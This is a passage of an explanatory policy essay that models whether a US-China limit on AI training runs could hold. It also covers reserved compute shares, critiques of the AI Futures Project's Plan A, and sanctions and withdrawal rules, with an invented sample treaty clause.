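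The second row gives the best argument that a reserved share would help to enforce a training limit. Shared safety research lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to about 2.6. The source of that extra 0.1 doesn't matter in the game, so medical research or access to shared compute would help just as much if each country valued it as much. But the benefit has to end when the agreement does. If the countries would get it anyway, it adds the same amount to every payoff and leaves the temptation to cheat unchanged. A national programme of AI tutors would therefore do little to deter two rivals from cheating, while a joint programme that a country would lose by cheating could do more.

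The sample pledge would be harder to sustain than the pause Gan modelled. Of the 1.5 each country gains by cooperating, 0.6 is money it saves by not developing stronger AI. Under the sample pledge, developers would keep spending on experiments and on runs below the limit. If there were no savings, cooperation would be worth 1.9, inspectors would need a 59% chance of catching a cheat in time, and the monitoring would cost about twice what each country gained. Research below the limit would also improve training methods, and a secret programme could use them.

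These numbers illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and assumed that inspectors never make false accusations. Even when restraint can hold, racing remains a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

The results also depend on how dangerous governments think AI is. When Gan instead used the risks from a scenario in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the threat to restart was not believable at first because restarting was so dangerous. An agreement could hold only from about month 6 to month 10, once safety research had made a race more survivable. With a much lower risk, an agreement brought so little benefit that it could hold only at the very start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* contains a second, simpler model with more encouraging results.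 In that model, an agreement is stable if a cheat's chance of winning is at most 75%, governments put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10% or more, and they value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests he values winning more highly than that. Better inspection can't correct this belief, but evidence of danger might.

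### What one country could do alone

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, so a training limit that excluded either country would leave much of frontier AI development unrestricted. In Gan's example, a leader that stopped alone would have 12 months before the follower passed it. That is long enough for useful safety research, but a permanent limit would continue long after the leader had lost its lead.

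The effect of a one-sided slowdown depends heavily on its rules. Gan simulated several American-style rules while the follower raced. With no rules, the chance of a global catastrophe was 80%. Reserving 25% of compute for safety and 70% for customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests, cut it to 41%. A monthly ceiling on risk raised it to 97%, because it slowed the leader mostly near the end, when AI was most dangerous, and gave the follower time to catch up. All three figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's programme stays dangerous after that, reserving compute helps much less, cutting the chance from 99% without rules to 86%.

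Other countries could adopt a reserved share without waiting for the United States or China. With a 15% share, the smaller country described earlier, which has 100,000 H100-equivalents that are busy 70% of the time, would reserve about 10,500 chips' worth of computing. Its universities could use it to test openly released models for dangerous behaviour, and its hospitals could run diagnostic software. The September call asks for trusted expertise and testing capacity in every region, and reserved compute would be a practical way to supply it.

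Reserving some compute for public benefit would not slow frontier development, because the country's data centres could still rent the rest of their chips to a foreign developer for a very large run, unless the country also adopted the training limit. A country with no frontier developers gives up little by adopting a limit. Doing so stops companies from moving there to escape a stricter one, but it has little effect as long as those companies can train at home.

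The larger benefit of going first may be experience. If some of the 22 leaders' countries agreed on what counts as beneficial use and published audited totals for a few years, the United States and China could later join a scheme that already worked. Going first would also show the drawbacks, including how many data centres were built elsewhere as a result. But seeing other countries reserve a share would not by itself give either power a reason to accept a training limit.

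### Would the two powers accept the terms?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives the fullest account of how the United States and China might restrain AI together, a proposal it calls Plan A. Critics mostly object to its politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay by a reader of the plan, argues that the plan explains how each country would monitor the other's compute but not how they would decide what to forbid. In one scene from the plan, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American experts want to ban the method, Chinese regulators think it is safe, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi gives in.

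The plan backs this bargaining with a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy much of the other's AI computing, but would lose its own in return. The critic doubts that a government would expose its economy to this without first knowing how disputes would be settled. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas with AI the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree with one another. A government could also use the threat for an unrelated purpose, for example if its own economy depended less on AI.

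One of the plan's authors replied for the AI Futures Project that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author argued that open research combined with mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise a solution to each dispute. This is a fair defence of the plan as a goal, but it gives a cautious government little reason to sign. The critic made the same point, replying that the missing procedures would hinder adoption.

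The critic also questions whether China would want a deal. China trails by perhaps eight months in AI models but leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, so its leaders may not believe that falling behind in AI would ruin them. The author concedes that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but thinks the United States would have a stronger reason to sign if China were catching up. So both governments are unlikely to be eager at the same time.

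Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no version of Plan A would suit both the United States and China. Washington would reject the plan because it would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, while Beijing would see a version that preserved America's lead as containment. Friedman also doubts that a president could reorganise private data centres as quickly as the plan requires when Congress, the courts and the states all have a say, or that China's ruling party would accept outside audits. By Friedman's account, the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

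The sample pledge avoids part of the first problem. Its limit of 10^26 FLOP settles in advance which runs are allowed, so the presidents would not have to argue over each new method. They would still need a way to settle disputes about measurement and to lower the limit as methods improved. The pledge does not avoid Friedman's problem, because an equal limit restricts the leading country more. The country that is behind can keep improving until it reaches the limit, while the leading country has to stop there.

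Friedman would start with narrow promises that each side can reverse, such as giving notice of large projects and allowing visits to declared civilian data centres, and add to them over time. This is more plausible than an early comprehensive agreement, and the new dialogue could be the first step. IFP similarly recommends using the talks to prepare verification methods and guidelines for rapid gains in capability. However, AI may advance faster than gradual diplomacy.

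### Holding countries to the pledge

The two pledges need different sanctions because a country that breaks the training limit threatens its rivals, while failing to reserve the promised compute and funding mostly lets down the people who would have benefited.

| Means | Training limit | Reserved share |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | Strong against importers, weaker against China, useless against the United States | Poor: fewer chips means less to reserve |
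| Shared benefits | Useful if a violator loses them | Useful, especially for poorer countries |
| Publicity | Mainly alerts other countries so they can respond | The main sanction |
| Reciprocal suspension | The main deterrent between rivals | Harmful |
| Withdrawal rules | Long notice, with inspections throughout | Short notice is acceptable |

#### Chips and shared benefits

The United States and its partners already use access to chips as leverage. On 15 November ten countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it and also supported the September call, so they have some interest in both oversight and good relations with the main supplier. A threat to stop their chip imports would be serious,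 but it would not stop a violation already under way, because the violating country would keep the chips it had.

China is a harder case. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, but Bessent said it was ordering few of them while it built up its own industry (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Friedman suggests relaxing export controls in return for compliance, but that will be worth less to China as its own chips improve. It would also speed up the follower. In Gan's example, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, so chip controls give the leader slightly more time to respond to cheating. Washington would have to decide whether it wanted the controls mainly for that extra time or as something to trade.

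Shared benefits could appeal to countries that would only be antagonised by threats to withhold chips. Members might get time on one another's reserved compute, or early use of medical models. If a government hid a training run, suspending its access to new research projects would be better than cutting off its hospitals' diagnostic software, which would punish patients.

#### Suspension, publicity and withdrawal

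Reciprocal suspension means that if one country breaks a promise, the others may stop keeping it too. This is the threat in Gan's game, and it suits the training limit because each country restrains itself in return for its rivals' restraint. It is a poor fit for the reserved share, because if China spent too little on safety research, the United States would make itself less safe by cutting its own. Publicity is the best sanction available between countries for the share, though the foreign aid record gives reason to expect only modest results. At home, a government can also fine companies that fall short or make them supply the missing compute hours later.

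Withdrawal rules matter because a government can leave openly instead of cheating. A notice period gives other countries time to prepare, but only if the departing country keeps to the limit and admits inspectors until the period ends. Otherwise it could complete a run at the sample limit within a month. Chips with built-in controls that enforce the rules would make a sudden exit harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a country able to make its own chips could still leave gradually by making chips without those controls.

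If several countries made the sample pledge to one another, an invented clause could read:

> *Breach and withdrawal.* A standing panel chosen by all parties will decide within 30 days whether a run exceeded the limit. If it did, the other parties may suspend the limit for themselves. A party that misses its reserved share will make up the missing chip-hours within two years, and the shortfall will not release any party from the limit. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice. During the notice period it will keep to the limit and admit inspectors.

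The panel would supply some of the procedure that Plan A lacks and make it harder for a government to use a doubtful measurement as an excuse to leave. But the clause has no good way to restore the agreement after a serious breach. Inspectors can't prove that a government has deleted every copy of a forbidden model, so its rivals might never agree to resume the limit. A powerful country could also ignore the panel or the 12-month notice period, and the others would have only the responses they had before they signed.
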